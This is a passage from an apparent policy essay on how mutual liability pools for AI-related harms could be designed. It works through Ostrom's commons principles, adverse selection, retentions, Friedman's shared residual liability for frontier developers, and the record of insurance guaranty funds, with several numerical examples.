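Stricter courts would have protected the fund but been hard on some of the people they turned away. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and a worker who waits until he is ill may find the money gone. Claiming early therefore makes sense when the fund is shrinking, even though it drains the fund faster.

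Courts also let claims reach companies with little involvement in asbestos, according to NBER's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Litigation*, a summary of White's research. With so many companies bankrupt, lawyers presumably looked for others that could still pay. Those firms had in effect joined a liability pool without agreeing to it.

AI screening tools could lead to a similar rush of claims. Everyone a faulty tool rejects has been exposed to the fault, but only some would have got the job, and it may be impossible to tell which. For now, most people with a good claim probably never make one. A pool could therefore receive too few claims for years, then far too many after one successful class action.

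Ostrom's principles are of limited help in dealing with people outside the pool, because they describe rules that a group makes for itself. Farmers who overdraw a canal belong to the group that runs it, so their neighbours can fine them. Job applicants and their lawyers don't belong to the deployers' pool and haven't agreed to its rules.

### The industry's standing

One firm's failure can hurt others even if they share no money. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), argue that such firms share a "pooled risk". King, Lenox and Barnett had earlier described one form of it, the "reputation commons", in which one firm's actions affect how outsiders judge the rest.

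Outsiders may lack the information to tell firms apart, or may find it easier to treat them alike. The American government, for example, could not work out which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up.

Share prices provide some evidence that one company's failure can harm its rivals. In a 1985 study that Barnett and King cite, Jarrell and Peltzman found that one drug company's recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them. In Barnett and King's own data, from the American chemical industry, an accident at one company did more harm to the others after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984. This harm fell after the industry set up Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, in 1989. The programme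 was a response to negative public perceptions, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

It is less clear that the programme made chemical plants cleaner. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied it and concluded in 2000 that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, put the result more bluntly, writing that the programme was incapable of reducing its members' emissions. Later research was more favourable. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that participants had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic chemicals. He also writes that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern.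 So for a time the industry may have repaired its reputation without doing much to reduce its pollution.

Yue and Ingram think self-regulation can do better than this if it includes effective sanctions and the power to exclude members. Their example is the New York Clearing House Association, a group of commercial banks. During a panic, doubts about one bank spread to the others, so each had an interest in its rivals' prudence. The banks had cooperated before and belonged to a close-knit community. They could measure what each member contributed and consumed, inspect one another, and expel free-riders. Antitrust law and the growth of government later limited how much such self-regulation the public would accept as legitimate.

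Rivals without those advantages may never get started. After a sweatshop scandal in 1995, some California clothing firms tried to form an alliance against sweatshops, but their competitors suspected a trick and stayed out. Ten lenders that compete for the same borrowers might be just as suspicious.

An industry's reputation meets the exclusion criterion, because careful deployers can't stop careless ones from working in the same industry. It only partly meets the depletion criterion, because any firm can damage the reputation, but a firm doesn't use it up by benefiting from it. Barnett and King accept that nobody can deplete an industry's reputation the way fishers deplete a fishery.

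Insurers' new exclusions for generative AI apply to careful and careless firms alike, so they look like a shared penalty of this kind. They are weak evidence of a damaged reputation, however, because insurers also worry about the size of possible losses and about what they can't observe. The shared part of the problem would shrink if insurers could tell firms apart. Munich Re, for example, evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance, so another vendor's failure should have less effect on the price of that insurance.

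### Incident reports

A store of incident reports meets neither criterion for a common-pool resource, since a password keeps outsiders out and reading a report doesn't use it up. Garrido-Merchán notes that the arrangement that shares a knowledge commons often also produces it. The Turia flowed before Valencia's farmers agreed to share its water, but a store of reports is empty until somebody files one. Ostrom's rules about taking turns therefore matter little here, while her concern with farmers who skip the canal cleaning applies well to deployers who read reports without filing any.

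### Stern's risk commons

Paul Stern, lead author on the 2009 work on emerging technologies, asked in *Design principles for global commons* (2011) how well Ostrom's list applies to global resources, such as the climate, and to "risk commons", his term for the shared hazards of new technologies.

He began with six traits of the local commons that Ostrom had studied. These commons are small in area and have from tens to a few thousand users, who draw on the resource deliberately. The same people gain from using it and lose if it fails. They share a culture and institutions, and they can learn from experience because the resource recovers within a human generation and its behavior is fairly stable.

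Global commons differ in all these respects. Millions or billions of people, from every culture and political system, damage the climate as a by-product of travelling or heating their homes. The heaviest users are often large companies, while much of the harm falls on people on other continents or not yet born. Learning is difficult because the damage may be irreversible, the system is changing, and there is only one planet to learn from.

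Ten lenders in one country fall in between. They are few and share institutions, like the users of a local commons, but they cause losses unintentionally, and much of the harm falls on applicants. They can learn from each year's lawsuits, though a model update may make those lessons out of date. They could not learn from a rare catastrophe until it was too late. Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that this inability to learn from experience makes rare catastrophic risks a different type of problem from the ordinary tragedy of the commons.

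Stern then judged whether each of Ostrom's principles applies to global resources and technological risks:

| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | No | A global resource has no meaningful edge |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly | Identifying the relevant conditions and enforcing rules worldwide |
| 3. A say in the rules | Yes | There are too many users, and those who gain are not those who lose |
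| 4. Monitors who answer to the users | Yes | The largest users are best placed to monitor and have reasons to underreport |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes | Authority to punish is limited when the parties are so far apart |
| 6. Cheap settlement of disputes | Yes | The parties may live under different legal systems, or in different centuries |
| 7. Freedom to organise | Yes | Local groups may push costs onto outsiders, or lack the knowledge to act |
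| 8. Nested layers | Yes | The same problems as for freedom to organise |

A "yes" here means that Stern thought the principle relevant. He could not make as strong a claim as Ostrom, because global commons offer few successes to study. His "no" on boundaries may also be too strict for a liability pool, which can decide which firms belong to it even though nobody can define the boundaries of AI's risks.

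He also reworded several principles. He replaced a say for most users with meaningful participation by "the range of interested and affected parties", which in a lenders' pool would also include loan applicants. He wanted authorities to give local groups knowledge and other resources, rather than just leave them alone.

Of Stern's changes to Ostrom's principles, the one to monitoring goes furthest. Valencia's farmers trusted a syndic who farmed on their own canal, but Stern wanted monitors who are independent of the users and accountable to everyone affected, because a large company that supplies the data on its own conduct has a conflict of interest. Yet monitors who answer to the users had the most striking record in Cox and colleagues' review. A pool that adopts Stern's version can't count on that record, because those communities were mostly monitoring a resource they depended on.

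Stern added four principles to Ostrom's eight:

- Invest in science. Users can't decide what to monitor or punish until they understand the resource, and some of the money may have to come from other people.
- Combine scientific analysis with broad deliberation. When the facts are uncertain, users are tempted to act on the most optimistic projection. Ten lenders would probably like to believe the lowest estimate of their model's error rate.
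- Plan for institutions to change as knowledge improves.
- Use several types of institution. The 2009 work by Stern and colleagues had argued that people who evade rules find a mixture harder to get round than a single type of rule.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The most serious difference between a fishery and a liability pool is who bears the harm. Fishers who take too many fish catch fewer later, so they all have a reason to agree on limits. When AI systems injure applicants or other people, deployers lose only what those people manage to recover from them.

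Suppose that only a quarter of the harm the ten deployers do turns into claims they have to pay. Each deployer's expected loss of $5 million then corresponds to $20 million of expected harm. Care cuts that harm to $8 million, which saves the deployer $3 million. A deployer acting alone would still pay for care if it cost $1 million, but not if it cost $4 million, even though it would prevent $12 million of harm. Ten deployers who trusted one another completely and never cheated would also refuse to pay $4 million, because a rule requiring care would cost each of them $1 million a year more than it saved.

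A retention can't solve this, because even a deployer that bears all its own claims saves too little. Better cooperation among members might make things worse for applicants if the members fought claims together. Ostrom avoided the problem by studying only users who could do little harm to outsiders.

Liability law can narrow the gap by making deployers pay for harm that the people they injured would otherwise bear. In this example, taking care becomes worthwhile for a deployer acting alone once more than a third of the harm leads to paid claims. As it becomes easier for injured people to sue and win, a liability pool becomes more like a fishery whose members suffer from their own overfishing.

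### How to recognise a counterpart

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats Ostrom's principles as mechanisms that curb destructive competition within a group while leaving room for experiment. It therefore makes sense to compare a liability pool with them by what each principle achieves. A pool could copy their outward form, with a membership list, inspectors and a scale of fines, and still do nothing to make its members more careful.

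Barnett and King, borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, warn against "bad functionalism", which means inferring an institution's purpose from a problem it might solve without checking that the problem existed. Matching liability pools to Ostrom's principles can lead to this mistake, because someone who looks for a counterpart to every principle will probably find one.

A stricter test is to establish what the principle does in a fishery, what would do the same job in a pool, and whether the pool meets the conditions the principle depends on. One condition is that the people who cooperate also suffer when cooperation fails. In a pool, this is true only of the losses that members pay for.

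In Valencia, a farmer waiting at the irrigation gate notices theft with almost no effort. In a pool, an auditor who checks whether each lender reviews its refusals might do the same job. But an open gate is easy to see, while the auditor needs access to the lender's records and enough skill to tell a real review from a token one. If the lenders keep their records closed, the auditor can't detect violations the way the farmer does.

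## Deciding who belongs to the pool and which losses it covers

In Valencia, the right to water belonged to particular fields, so everyone on the canal knew who could claim a turn. A liability pool also has to define who its members are and which losses it covers, and it has to do both before firms join. Fink Jensen (2017), who treats mutual insurers as common-pool resources, points out that excluding people is costly once they are members.

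### Who might belong

The smallest plausible pool would contain only the companies that build the most capable models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these "frontier" developers form a mutual to insure one another against catastrophes. Members could jointly fund safety research that each would otherwise leave to the others, and put pressure on a careless rival. The lead author works for a company that develops standards for insuring AI, so he has an interest in this market growing.

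The pool's members would be easy to identify, but there would be very few of them. Three companies supply more than 80 per cent of the foundation models (general-purpose models on which other firms build products) that businesses use. If a pool had five equal members and one caused a $10 billion loss, each would owe $2 billion, including the four whose competitor had made the mistake.

The boundary would also move as models improve, because Trout and colleagues define frontier AI as models no more than about a year behind the best. A developer that released nothing for eighteen months could fall outside that definition while thousands of businesses were still using its old models. Membership would have to depend on whether a developer's models are still in use as well as on how advanced they are.

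Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, proposes larger pools, one per sector, starting with financial services, human resources and healthcare. Each would include both the vendors that supply AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. She separates the sectors because judging a hiring tool takes different expertise from judging a diagnostic tool. Putting vendors and deployers in the same pool would let the rejected bookkeeper claim from it without first working out whether the retailer or its vendor was to blame.

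Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, also think member-owned pools are plausible in sectors where firms use AI in similar ways. They think a reinsurance pool for AI-using firms in general would be hard to define, presumably because so many firms now use AI. Firms with similar risks can agree more easily on what each should pay, but they are also more likely to rent the same software and suffer from the same faulty update.

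### Why careful firms leave

Afroze would make membership compulsory for firms that use AI heavily. She suggests including, for example, organisations that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year and vendors whose systems process more than 100,000 credit applications a year. Pools might start as voluntary, with the requirement phased in over several years.

One of her reasons is free-riding, since a firm outside the pool would still benefit if the pool made the whole industry safer. The other is adverse selection, which can empty a voluntary pool even when every firm in it would like to be insured.

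Suppose five deployers, A to E, expect AI claims of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year. Each knows its own risk, but the pool can't tell them apart and charges them all the average. Each firm dislikes uncertainty enough to pay up to 25 per cent more than its expected claims, so A will pay at most $25,000, B $50,000, C $75,000, D $100,000 and E $125,000.

| Year | Members | Contribution each | Who leaves |
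|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | $60,000 | A and B |
| 2 | C, D, E | $80,000 | C |
| 3 | D, E | $90,000 | Nobody |

Once A and B leave, the contribution rises above what C will pay, so C leaves too and only the two riskiest firms remain. C's own risk has not changed, and C would have stayed if A and B had.

How strongly this would affect AI pools is uncertain. Trout and colleagues think the danger is high by default, because two systems that look alike from outside can have very different safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied greatly, apparently because the models' safeguards differed.

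But adverse selection occurs only if firms know their own risk better than the pool does. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey in which only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A firm that doesn't keep track of its agents may not realise it is a bad risk, in which case it would have no special reason to join. Even the article Afroze cites on this point, by Siegelman in the *Yale Law Journal*, is subtitled "An Exaggerated Threat".

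### What compulsion cures

If the law required all five firms to belong, the contribution would stay at $60,000 and the pool would survive. A would pay $40,000 a year more than its expected claims, and E would pay $40,000 less. A could not leave, but it would have as much reason as before to resent the arrangement. Afroze would reduce the subsidy by charging less to members with better safety practices, which requires the pool to identify them.

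Compulsory membership doesn't reduce moral hazard, since a firm that has to belong can still skip its audits. Nor does it reduce correlated losses. It could even weaken discipline, because the pool can't threaten to expel members. Afroze would let a pool suspend cover for members that don't meet its standards until they improve. But if a suspended firm keeps using its software, the people it harms during the suspension could go uncompensated, and they are probably the people most likely to need the pool.

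Any threshold also creates a new boundary to argue about. A retailer that screens 9,000 applicants a year would be outside the pool, and a larger one might divide its hiring among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Suppose the retailer that rejected the bookkeeper is below the threshold, but its vendor, which serves hundreds of retailers, is above the one for vendors. The pool would need a rule on whether the vendor's membership covers her claim. Without one, her compensation would depend on the retailer's size.

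### The Dutch bread funds

Some pools keep their members without making membership compulsory or testing applicants' risk. In 2004 the Netherlands abolished public disability insurance for self-employed workers, many of whom could not afford a private policy. In 2006 some of them started the first broodfonds, or "bread fund", in which members pay a monthly contribution and support any member who is ill for a long time. By October 2020 there were 595 groups with about 26,900 members (Vriens and Buskens, 2020, *Managing Risk Heterogeneity in Risk-Sharing Groups*).

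A group has between 20 and 50 members, and some that grew too big have split in two. Newcomers commonly have to live or work in the same municipality, and one or two existing members have to introduce them. The groups don't ask about newcomers' health, because they believe that risk can't be estimated precisely and that everyone deserves basic support. Sick members don't need a doctor's note, but the others expect to hear how they are recovering.

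*Mutuals on the Move* (Vriens and De Moor, 2020) compares these groups with the small mutuals of the nineteenth century, whose members usually came from one community. Neighbours could vouch for a newcomer and had a rough idea of the risk they were admitting. Members also felt bad about taking too much from people they knew. As the mutuals grew, members lost touch and became less able to watch one another.

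A 2017 survey of 5,192 bread-fund members, about half of the total, suggests that unequal risk weakens these groups only slightly. Vriens and Buskens measured how much members' ratings of their own health varied within each group and how committed members felt. Members of more varied groups were less committed, and the effect was stronger among healthier members, who have more reason to leave. But the estimated difference in commitment between the most uniform group and the most varied was only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Feelings of solidarity mattered much more. The researchers couldn't survey people who had already left, so the results may understate the problem. In an online experiment with 430 British participants, however, making risks more unequal had no significant effect on whether people took part.

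Ten lenders in one region could copy the size limit and the introductions. They would probably learn which of them cuts corners on training, but knowing one another wouldn't help them detect a fault in the model they all rent. Bread funds also insure a risk that suits them, because the benefit is limited to a basic income for up to two years and 45 self-employed people rarely fall ill at the same time. Even so, the funds don't guarantee payment if the money runs out, although they have a system for supporting one another. In the past, small mutuals were more likely than large insurers to go bankrupt when cheating went undetected. Limiting a pool to members who know one another therefore seems better suited to frequent, modest losses than to a class action.

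### When a person approves the output

Suppose a recruiter at the retailer opens the bookkeeper's application, sees the low score, and clicks "reject" eight seconds later. Leung and colleagues explain that AI here could be the cause of the loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed, or just part of the background. A different insurance policy may apply under each description.

A pool has to choose a definition before the claim arrives, and there are at least three candidates:

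| The pool pays if | Is the bookkeeper's claim covered? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The system acted without human approval | No, because the recruiter clicked | One token click puts a loss outside the pool |
| The decision would have been different without the system | Yes, if the evidence shows this | Nobody can be sure what the recruiter would have done |
| The member used the system at any point in the decision | Yes | The pool also pays for ordinary human prejudice |

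Workday says in court that its customers make the hiring decisions. Under the narrowest definition of a covered loss, a vendor in its position would have to argue the opposite to collect from the pool. Under the broadest definition, a retailer with a prejudiced recruiter would be tempted to blame the software for the recruiter's discrimination.

The middle definition is probably the fairest, and records can make it easier to apply. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers look at how often people override a system. If the recruiter accepted 995 of the last 1,000 recommendations, the score almost certainly determined the outcome. If she rejected a third of them, the pool would have more reason to ask what she saw in the application.

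Members want the pool to be fair, but they also want it to replace cover that insurers have withdrawn. Afroze quotes an exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley that removes claims from any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". If the retailer's ordinary policy excludes every loss that involved AI and the pool covers only losses that AI caused, the retailer bears the losses that involved AI but had another cause. To close this gap, the pool has to use the broad definition and accept some claims for losses that were really caused by people.

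Some insurers, such as Munich Re, insure an AI system's measured performance, so they do not have to establish what caused a loss. A pool could likewise pay when an audit finds an error rate above 5 per cent. This would be cheap to administer, but an applicant wrongly rejected by a system with a 4 per cent error rate would get nothing.

Other policies list the failures they cover, such as "AI model error" or a chatbot's invented facts. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials rather than contracts. They found no product that expressly covered "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without permission. A pool would have to decide whether the lender alone or all ten members would bear the loss if a loan officer caused one by pasting a loan application into an unapproved chatbot.

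A companion study matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven insurance products covered model drift, the gradual decline in a system's accuracy as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered fraud with faked voices or video, the most frequent threat in recent incidents. Drift may cause losses that never become public, but the mismatch is a reason for a pool not to simply copy insurers' lists of covered threats.

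### One loss or forty

A pool's rules must also define what counts as one loss. Suppose forty applicants sue one of the ten lenders over the same fault and each wins $30,000. The lender bears the first $50,000 of every loss. If the awards count as forty losses, each is under $50,000 and the lender pays the whole $1.2 million. If they count as one loss, the lender pays $50,000 and the pool pays $1.15 million.

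After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers fought over whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place. Trout and colleagues think this test works poorly for digital failures, and suggest that contracts specify what connects losses, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset are a single loss.

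The date of a loss matters more to a pool than to an ordinary insurer, because the members who pay may change from year to year. Suppose a fault causes lenders to wrongly refuse applicants in 2027, and the applicants sue in 2029. If the pool assigns the loss to the date of the refusals, it may have to collect from a lender that left in 2028. If it uses the date of the claim, a lender that joined in 2029 helps pay for refusals that happened before it arrived. The second rule also encourages adverse selection, since a lender that discovers an old fault could join before anyone sues.

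Time limits on claims help, but they leave some people without compensation. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability generally allows ten years for property claims (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). For personal injury, many countries have extended the period to thirty years, because radiation can take decades to make people ill. Harm from a biased algorithm may also build up slowly, and it is harder to trace to one source.

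### Failures in someone else's model

Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach for now is to exclude losses caused by failures of the upstream model, which is the foundation model a deployer's software is built on. These failures include outages, invented facts and systemic defects.

This exclusion would remove much of the ten lenders' reason for having a pool. In the earlier example, a faulty update left six of them owing $450,000 each. If the fault had come from an upstream model, the pool would have paid nothing. The exclusion would protect the fund by leaving members uncovered for a loss they can do little to prevent.

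Excluding upstream failures would also be hard in practice. As Trout and colleagues acknowledge, without proper technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether the upstream model failed or the deployer set it up badly. If the pool has to prove that the fault lay upstream, a lender that keeps poor records might do better than a careful one. If the lender has to prove that the fault did not lie upstream, honest members will lose some valid claims.

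A limit may work better than an exclusion. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start limiting the total they will pay for a single provider's failure. If the lenders' pool set its limit at $1.2 million, it would pay half of the $2.4 million owed to the six lenders after their retentions, or $200,000 each. The pool would also know in advance the most that one upstream failure could cost it.

### Firms and people outside the line

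Some of the harm will come from models whose developers don't belong to any pool. These may include open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and run. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a model released by an American firm. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company may be liable under local law, but the developer's responsibility is unsettled. The developer may have no contract with the company and receive no payment that a pool could take a share of.

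A pool of deployers handles free models better than a pool of developers does, because the hospital or lender that uses a free model can still contribute. But if vendors pass their contributions on to customers, free models become relatively cheaper, and some deployers below the threshold may switch to them. Compulsory membership could then move part of the risk outside the pool.

Foreign firms pose a similar problem. Afroze proposes that members specify in their contracts which country's pool handles claims from which region, but this binds only firms that have joined. Nuclear treaties have left similar gaps. Tran notes that until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna conventions operated separately, so an accident in a country belonging to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country belonging to the other. China had reactors but belonged to neither. A government could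 require local deployers to buy only from vendors that belong to a pool, but that would do little for people harmed by a foreign service they use directly.

The people harmed are nearly always outside the pool's membership. If the pool only reimburses its members, a harmed loan applicant's compensation depends on whether the lender is solvent and followed the pool's rules. Afroze would let victims claim directly from the pool without proving fault. The pool would pay them first, then recover the money from any member that had been negligent or broken the rules. This protects applicants from disputes between the pool and its members, though they would still have to show that their loss meets the pool's definition. A board elected by vendors and deployers would write that definition, and narrowing it would save the pool's members money.

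Afroze intends these claims to replace lawsuits, but that would take legislation, since a contract among members can't remove the bookkeeper's right to sue.

Stern objects that global risks have no meaningful boundary. A contract-based pool avoids part of this objection because its members can list who belongs, what the fund contains and which claims it will pay. In Cox and colleagues' review, clear boundaries around users were more strongly associated with success than clear boundaries around the resource, which is encouraging for a pool with a firm membership list. But Valencia's boundary enclosed the water, the fields and the people who would suffer if the canal failed, which was most of what mattered to its farmers. The pool's boundary encloses a fund and a set of promises, but Stern's objection still holds for nearly everyone the risk could hurt, because they and much of the risk remain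 outside it.

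## Setting each member's contribution

Ostrom's second principle is that rules should fit local conditions and balance what members take with what they give. In Spain, for example, the heaviest water users paid higher fees. This balance seems to matter a lot, since it was one of the features most closely associated with success in Cox and colleagues' review.

In a liability pool, the counterpart to a water fee based on field size is a contribution that rises with the risk a member brings. This is harder to set, because farmers can see who has the bigger field, while a deployer's risk is mostly hidden until something goes wrong. The pool has to base contributions on some visible sign of risk, such as past losses, size or test results.

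### Three ways to make care pay

In the earlier example of ten deployers that share their $50 million losses equally, taking care costs a member $1 million a year and saves the pool $3 million, but the member's share of that saving is only $0.3 million.

A retention changes this. Suppose each member keeps a share r of its own losses and the ten split the rest equally. A member then bears r directly, plus a tenth of the remaining 1 − r. In millions of dollars a year, care saves it

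3 × (r + (1 − r)/10).

Care is worth its cost when this is more than 1, which requires r to be above about 26 per cent.

| Share of its own losses a member keeps | What a $50 million loss costs the member | What care saves the member per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.0 million | $0.30 million |
| 10% | $9.5 million | $0.57 million |
| 20% | $14.0 million | $0.84 million |
| 30% | $18.5 million | $1.11 million |
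| 50% | $27.5 million | $1.65 million |

The threshold hardly rises as the pool grows. It is about 33 per cent with a hundred members and never exceeds a third, because care costs a third of what it saves. The price of care affects the threshold much more. If care cost $2 million, each member would have to keep 63 per cent of its losses, which would defeat much of the purpose of a pool.

A retention also works only if the member can pay it. A deployer that would go bankrupt if it owed more than $12 million can keep at most that much of a $50 million loss. Taking care then saves it $0.72 million a year, which is too little to make care worthwhile.

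The ten lenders in the first example had a fixed retention. Here, a fixed retention of $13 million would give a member as much reason to prevent a $50 million loss as a 26 per cent share would. But once the damage passed $13 million, the member would pay only a tenth of each further dollar, so a percentage share gives it more reason to switch off a faulty system quickly.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that a retention is just the absence of insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, replies that even a small retention can change behaviour a lot, because people don't respond to insurance in proportion to how much they have. In the arithmetic above, Abraham and Schwarcz are right, because members take care only to the extent that the pool leaves them uninsured.

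Experience rating means charging a member more after it has a loss, as car insurers do after an accident. Care lowers a deployer's yearly chance of a loss from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If the ten share losses equally and the surcharge goes to the other nine, care becomes worthwhile once the surcharge exceeds about $11.7 million per loss. Spread over five years, that is about $2.3 million a year, which is easier to survive than a $13 million bill. But the member might leave or go bankrupt before it finishes paying.

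Past losses are also a noisy sign of risk. A careful deployer has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding a loss for five years, but a careless one still has a 59 per cent chance. A clean record is almost no evidence about the risk of a catastrophe expected once in several centuries. Trout adds that when claims arrive many years after the harm, as they did with asbestos, a higher premium comes too late to change behaviour, and the firm responsible may no longer exist.

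A pool can also charge less to members whose safeguards pass a test. If the other members pay for the discount and the test is perfect, a discount of just over $0.7 million makes care worthwhile, because the member already recovers $0.3 million. If careful members pass 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 30 per cent, taking care raises the chance of a discount by 60 percentage points, so the discount has to exceed about $1.2 million. A large discount can therefore work with a fairly poor test, but it also makes it more tempting to prepare for the test instead of improving the system.

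### Shared residual liability

All three methods leave members responsible for sums they may not have. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a legal rule for this problem. He argues that no developer could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount, and the victims bear the remaining losses.

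Under Friedman's proposal, a court first decides under ordinary law that a developer is liable for a catastrophe. The developer pays as much of the damages as it can, and the other frontier developers must pay the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. He suggests estimating riskiness with a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters in a firm's models, and revenue from AI products. He compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, charges banks according to a mix of financial and risk measures.

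For example, suppose developer A causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $40 billion. Four other developers then owe the remaining $60 billion. If courts rarely found developers liable, the four would have little to fear, as Friedman acknowledges.

One objection is moral hazard, since A might be less careful if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is the exhaustion threshold, under which nobody else pays until A has run out of money. He calls A's solvency "a kind of deductible". A loses its $40 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme does not make a catastrophe cheaper for A.

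He then considers reasons to relax this rule. A might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. The law could instead make the others pay once damages exceed a fixed sum or a percentage of what A can afford, or let a public authority decide. It could also keep the exhaustion rule but allow exceptions.

Each of these alternatives would bring back some moral hazard, because A would keep money it now stands to lose. Friedman would limit this by treating the other firms' payments as loans that A has to repay, and by restricting A's access to government grants and legal protections. Leaving the decision to an authority seems riskiest, because a developer that expected officials to consider it too important to fail could take more risk. The largest developers would have the most reason to expect this.

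Friedman also points out that moral hazard already exists. Today the public bears the damage that a developer can't pay for, and under his scheme the developer's rivals would bear it. Unlike the public, rivals may be able to do something about a reckless developer if they can find out what it is doing.

He expects developers to protect themselves from this new liability by forming mutuals, as many large American law firms have done. A mutual could offer basic cover to firms that meet minimum safety standards and more cover to those that exceed them, with contributions scaled to risk. The legal duty would apply to whatever the mutual could not pay.

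### Testing the formula

Friedman writes that the safer a firm is, the less it would owe. Whether this is true depends on what goes into the formula. His shorter statement of the proposal, Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only computing power and revenue as examples. Suppose the law averages each firm's share of these two, leaving out A:

| Developer | Share of computing power | Share of AI revenue | Share of the bill | Owes |
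|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 30% | 35% | $21 billion |
| C | 30% | 40% | 35% | $21 billion |
| D | 20% | 20% | 20% | $12 billion |
| E | 10% | 10% | 10% | $6 billion |

Suppose B now spends heavily on safety and halves its chance of causing a catastrophe, while C does nothing. Both still owe $21 billion, because contributions depend on each member's share of computing power. B could lower its bill by shrinking, but if it runs its extra safety tests on additional chips, its share rises and it owes more than C.

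Adding the number of parameters wouldn't fix this. Friedman warns that a regulation with a fixed parameter threshold could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may achieve the same capabilities with fewer parameters. His formula would have the same weakness.

Size is still a reasonable first guess at risk. A developer with more computing power can probably build more capable models, and one with more revenue probably has more people relying on them. B also has a strong reason to avoid causing a catastrophe itself, since it would lose everything it has, but the formula doesn't strengthen that reason.

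The natural fix is to base contributions partly on the quality of each firm's safeguards, much as the FDIC uses risk measures. Somebody would have to measure the safeguards, though, and the effect might be modest. If there is a 1-in-200 chance each year that a rival leaves a $60 billion shortfall, B's expected bill is $105 million a year. A 20 per cent discount for good safeguards would save B $21 million a year, which is probably not a lot for a company that could owe $21 billion.

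### What guaranty funds did to insurers

Friedman's model is the insurance guaranty fund, which pays an insolvent insurer's customers. American states set these funds up from about 1970, after a federal proposal for a national scheme alarmed state regulators. *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1999) describes how they work. Every insurer licensed in a state has to belong. When one fails, the fund pays its customers' claims, usually up to $300,000 to $500,000 each. The state sells the failed company's assets, and the fund receives on average only 37 cents for each dollar of assets the company had before it failed. The fund then charges the surviving insurers for the shortfall in proportion to the premiums they collect, regardless of how risky they are.

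Guaranty funds therefore have both an exhaustion threshold and a formula based on size. If Friedman is right that an exhaustion threshold largely contains moral hazard, insurers should not have become much more reckless after the funds were introduced.

Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996) tested this in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*. States adopted the laws at different times between 1969 and 1982, which made it easier to separate their effect from other changes. The evidence suggested that insurers' investments became riskier after adoption, but the increase was statistically significant only for insurers owned by shareholders, not for mutuals. A likely reason is that a mutual's customers own it, so the owners can't keep the gains from risky investments while leaving the customers with the losses.

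Bohn and Hall studied property and casualty insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. They explain that selling insurance is a way to borrow money, because the premium arrives now and the claims come later. With a guaranty fund, customers have little reason to avoid a shaky insurer or demand a much lower price, so an insurer close to bankruptcy can raise cash by selling many cheap policies. In the working-paper version, Bohn and Hall (1997) report that more than a third of the failed companies had increased their premium income by over 50 per cent in the two years before they failed. Growth was fastest in the types of insurance where claims take longest to arrive. The pattern was weaker where regulators had more resources.

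Because this study examined only companies that failed, and fast growth can itself ruin an insurer, it can't prove that guaranty funds caused the growth. Consistent with that explanation, Lee and Smith found that insurers' claims fell as a share of premiums by more than the funds' charges could account for, which might mean that insurers were understating future claims. They suggested pricing the fund's protection to reduce the reward for doing this.

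An exhaustion threshold doesn't remove moral hazard, because moral hazard affects a failing firm's customers as well as the firm itself. An insurer's customers stop checking whether it is solvent once somebody else guarantees its promises. Similarly, a business that relies on an AI developer's promise to cover its legal costs has a reason to check whether the developer could pay, but it might stop checking if every other developer guaranteed that promise.

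The effect would probably be smaller if shared residual liability covered only injured outsiders, who never chose the developer and had no chance to check its finances. But the result for mutuals is less reassuring than it looks, because the firms that might take more risk in Friedman's scheme are the developers, and an investor-owned developer is more like a shareholder-owned insurer than a mutual.

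Guaranty funds also limit what the surviving firms pay, usually to 2 per cent of premiums a year, and many states let insurers recover part of it from taxpayers. If the four developers had combined AI revenue of $200 billion and a similar cap applied, they would pay $4 billion a year, so the victims would wait 15 years to receive their full $60 billion.

### The record of cyber insurance

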